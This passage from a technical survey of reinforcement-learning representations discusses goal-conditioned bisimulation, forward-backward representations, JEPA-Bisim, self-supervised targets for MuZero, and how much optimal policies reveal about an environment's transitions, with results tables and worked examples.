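Bastankhah and colleagues tested the idea in a maze, with a simulated four-legged robot and in a simulated kitchen, adding random noise to each observation. The empowerment codes were about a thousand times more sensitive to relevant features than to noise. In the maze, a linear model could recover both coordinates from the codes almost perfectly, including the vertical one, which deep bisimulation had largely dropped when the reward depended only on horizontal position. When agents later learned from a reward, those given the frozen codes did substantially better in all three environments than those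 given the noisy observations.

### Using every state as a goal

Another approach is to train on a large family of rewards, one for each goal the agent might have to reach. Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, apply bisimulation to pairs of a state and a goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Two pairs are alike if the same actions earn the same rewards in both. A second encoder, ψ, then learns codes for single states whose difference matches the code φ for the pair:

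ψ(g) − ψ(s) = φ(s, g)

This lets a person specify a goal by analogy. To ask for a closed drawer, the person can show a different drawer before and after someone closes it. The agent calculates φ from these two images and applies it to the drawer in front of it.

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues state that if every state can be a goal, ψ is sufficient for any reward that depends only on the state. Exact goal-conditioned bisimulation could merge two states s and t for every goal only if each action had the same expected reward in both. Since that expected reward is the probability that the action leads to the goal, each action must have the same probability of reaching each next state from s as from t. This would separate the two starting states in the two-bit example, because 11 can follow s but never s′. Considering each goal separately is enough to distinguish them, although considering each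 bit separately was not, because each goal identifies a complete state.

The guarantee conflicts with ignoring distractions. If the state includes a background video and every state can be a goal, some goals specify a particular background, so ψ has to keep the background whenever it is predictable. Restricting the goals to those that concern only a drawer lets ψ drop the video, but the guarantee then no longer covers every reward.

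Hansen-Estruch and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm on drawers and objects that it had not seen in training. The table gives success rates averaged over five runs:

| Test | Goal-conditioned bisimulation | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 0.533 | 0.483 |
| Drawer, video background | 0.448 | 0.283 |
| Button and drawer | 0.440 | 0.522 |
| Button and drawer, video background | 0.322 | 0.255 |
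| Goal given by analogy | 0.403 | 0.280 |
| Goal given by analogy, video background | 0.303 | 0.145 |

The method's advantage is clearest when the background is distracting or the goal comes from an analogy. All six tests involve reaching goals, so they don't check the claim about other rewards.

Forward-backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, aim to produce a policy for any state-based reward without further learning. Despite the name, they are different from the two empowerment codes. The method trains a family of policies π_z, where z is a list of numbers. It predicts how often each policy will visit each state, with later visits discounted, as a product of two learned codes:

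visits to s′ after action a in s = F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′)

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the training data that comes from s′. Given a reward function r, the agent calculates

z_r = Σ ρ(s′) r(s′) B(s′)

Multiplying the visits to each state by that state's reward and summing over states gives the policy's action values, F(s, a, z) · z_r. Training makes each policy π_z choose the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. When z = z_r, the policy therefore chooses the best action according to its own action values, which is the Bellman condition for an optimal policy. Successor features, by contrast, describe only the policies for which the agent has learned them.

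This is exact only if the codes are long enough. For a fixed z, the predicted visits form a matrix with a row for each starting state and a column for each visited state. This matrix is invertible if we count the starting state as the first visit. With n states, a product of codes can reproduce it only if each code contains at least n numbers. So a representation that covers every reward function exactly again can't compress the states.

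With shorter codes, two rewards that produce the same z_r get the same policy. Suppose B records the bin and the parcel's weight but not its colour, and red and blue parcels are equally common in the data. A reward of 1 for sorting by colour then gives the same z_r as a reward of ½ for every delivery, so the robot takes each parcel to the nearest bin. Bastankhah and colleagues also object that such methods inherit the biases of the dataset they learn from.

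In *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation*, Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban (2026) adapt goal-conditioned bisimulation for mazes with new layouts. They replace the difference in reward with the difference between the actions the agent took towards each goal. Two state-goal pairs are then alike if similar movements lead from the state to the goal, wherever each pair is in the maze. They also train each skill on a code that groups states where actions have similar effects, so a skill such as moving left works in any corridor.

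However, the skills can't depend on layout details that this code leaves out. To earn a reward for reaching one particular corridor, the agent needs a planner or a second policy that knows where it is and chooses among the skills. Abbasfar and colleagues assume a deterministic environment and train on data from a single layout. In several maze environments, they report better generalisation to new layouts than leading methods that also learn to reach goals from recorded data.

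### Bisimulation without a reward term

It may seem simpler to delete the reward from the bisimulation distance and compare only what follows. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, do this to improve an existing model that plans from images. That model, DINO-WM, uses a frozen, pretrained image encoder and learns to predict the next code. It has trouble with backgrounds that it didn't see in training. Toso and colleagues add a small encoder that compresses each image patch from 384 numbers to 32, and train the distance between two codes w and w′ to match a target:

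‖w − w′‖ = γ ‖T(w, a) − T(w′, a′)‖

T predicts the next code. The actions a and a′ come from separate recordings and need not be the same.

This target has the same problem that Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong found when rewards are constant. With no difference in reward to keep the codes apart, the exact solution merges every state. Toso and colleagues prevent this collapse by adding a term to their loss that forces the codes to spread out in some directions. The pretrained codes for their images vary most along a direction that mainly reflects background and layout, so the researchers designed the term to avoid preserving that direction. Which details survive therefore depends heavily on this term, not just on bisimulation.

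Toso and colleagues also prove that planning costs for two states can differ by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the states and to T, the number of steps planned. With a reward term, the factor (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) replaces T, and it never exceeds 10 when γ is 0.9. They describe the larger factor as a drawback of learning without rewards. But if the distance has its exact solution of zero everywhere, the theorem applies only to codes that are nearly the same for all states.

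The new model still had a practical benefit in the tests. In a maze with the original background, it reached 78% of its goals and DINO-WM reached 80%, a difference of one episode in 50. Across four background changes and a test with moving distractors, DINO-WM's success rate fell by an average of 21.5%, while the new model's rose by 3.1%. Training DINO-WM on varied backgrounds reduced its average drop to 7.8%.

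On an object-pushing task with only 1,000 training samples, the new model succeeded 36% of the time when the images were unchanged, compared with 48% for DINO-WM. Its success rate fell much less when the images changed, averaging about 33%, compared with 25% for DINO-WM. A representation that ignores the background can't be used for a goal that depends on it, such as driving to whichever wall is green. The tests varied the background and the goal but kept the same kind of task.

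### Whether prediction helps MuZero on new tasks

MuZero's original losses train its representation only on rewards, values and policies, so adding a target that doesn't depend on reward might make the representation more reusable. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* with three such targets: reconstructing the image, predicting the agent's own next representation, and distinguishing the real future from unrelated moments, which is called contrastive learning.

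They distinguished between new surroundings and new rewards. To test new surroundings, they used Procgen, 16 video games that each generate new levels but keep the same aim. MuZero's average score on unseen levels was 0.50, on a scale from each game's minimum score to its maximum. It rose to 0.57 with image reconstruction, 0.63 with contrastive learning and 0.64 with prediction of the next code. These targets helped very little when MuZero had trained on ten levels, but substantially when it had trained on 100 or more.

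Adding image reconstruction as a training target also changed what the code contained. In one game, MuZero's predicted code no longer gave the character's precise position five steps ahead unless the model was also trained to reconstruct images. The position matters for reward in this game, so training on reward alone had lost a detail that the agent needed.

For new rewards, Anand and colleagues used Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. They trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks and tested them on different ones, first without further training and then with 10 million steps of practice:

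| Training tasks | Agent | Success without practice | Success after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | MuZero | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| 10 | MuZero with reconstruction | 25.0% | 97.5% |
| 45 | MuZero | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| 45 | MuZero with reconstruction | 18.5% | 81.7% |

Reconstruction made almost no difference before practice. Final scores after practice were a few points higher with reconstruction, but Anand and colleagues found no benefit when they measured success over the whole practice period, and some of the extra targets may have slowed learning. Pretrained agents, with or without reconstruction, learned new tasks faster than agents that started from scratch.

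Anand and colleagues suggest that MuZero may over-represent features that mattered in the training tasks, as we would expect if its representation merges states by reward. Their other explanations are that the recorded experience came mostly from behaviour that suited the old tasks, and that an agent on a new task has to discover what earns a reward before it can use what it knows. They suspect that this exploration may be the main obstacle. If so, even a perfect representation would have helped only a little.

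Later results are more encouraging about reward-free targets, but few of them isolate a change of reward. Kim and colleagues' Atari comparison, for example, also changed the images and rules. The frozen empowerment codes come closer, because agents learned them without a reward and still used them well once they were given one. But the codes were compared with noisy raw observations, so the result mainly shows that they removed the noise while keeping the information needed for one reward in each environment.

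### What optimal behaviour reveals about the environment

The reverse question is how much an agent must know about its environment to maximise one reward, or all of them. One measure of this is how much an observer could learn about the environment from the agent's choices.

With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ deterministic policies, so learning which one is optimal can reveal at most n log₂ m bits. For 12 states and two actions, this is 12 bits. Describing the environment takes 24 log₂ 12, or about 86 bits, even if every move is deterministic, because each of the 24 state-action pairs can lead to any of 12 states.

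An optimal policy can reveal the full n log₂ m bits. It does so when the reward depends only on the state and varies between states, the observer considers all actions in each state interchangeable before seeing the policy, and ties between actions have probability zero. Swapping the labels of two actions in one state then swaps which of them is best there and changes nothing else. Every policy is therefore equally likely to be optimal, so learning which one is optimal provides exactly n log₂ m bits for any such reward.

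The optimal actions for every possible reward reveal much more, but they still may not determine the transition probabilities. Consider two environments, each with two states and two actions, and a discount factor of 0.9:

| | Action a changes the state | Action b changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| First environment | Half the time | Always |
| Second environment | Never | One time in 20 |

The same actions are optimal in both environments for every reward function. For example, suppose state 2 gives a reward of 1 at each step, state 1 gives 0, and choosing action b in state 1 incurs a penalty. In the first environment, an agent that always chooses a is equally likely to be in either state after one step, so starting in state 2 is worth 1 more than starting in state 1. Choosing b in state 1 raises the chance of moving to state 2 by ½, which is worth 0.9 × ½ × 1 = 0.45. In the second environment,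 an agent that always chooses a stays in state 2 forever, which is worth 10 more than staying in state 1. Choosing b in state 1 raises the chance of moving to state 2 by 1/20, which is worth 0.9 × 1/20 × 10 = 0.45. In both environments, b is worth choosing in state 1 only if the penalty is less than 0.45.

To state the general rule, let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities for action a in one environment, P′_a the matrix in the other, and I the identity matrix. The two environments have the same optimal actions for every reward R(s, a) exactly when a single matrix M satisfies

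I − γP′_a = (I − γP_a)M for every action a

If such an M exists, then a list of values V′ solves the Bellman equation in the second environment exactly when MV′ solves it in the first. Each action then falls short of the best one by the same amount in both environments. The converse also holds. The rewards that make all actions equally good in every state have the form R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′) for some list of values V. If the optimal actions are always the same in both environments, this set of rewards must also be the same, which is possible only if the matrices are related by some M.
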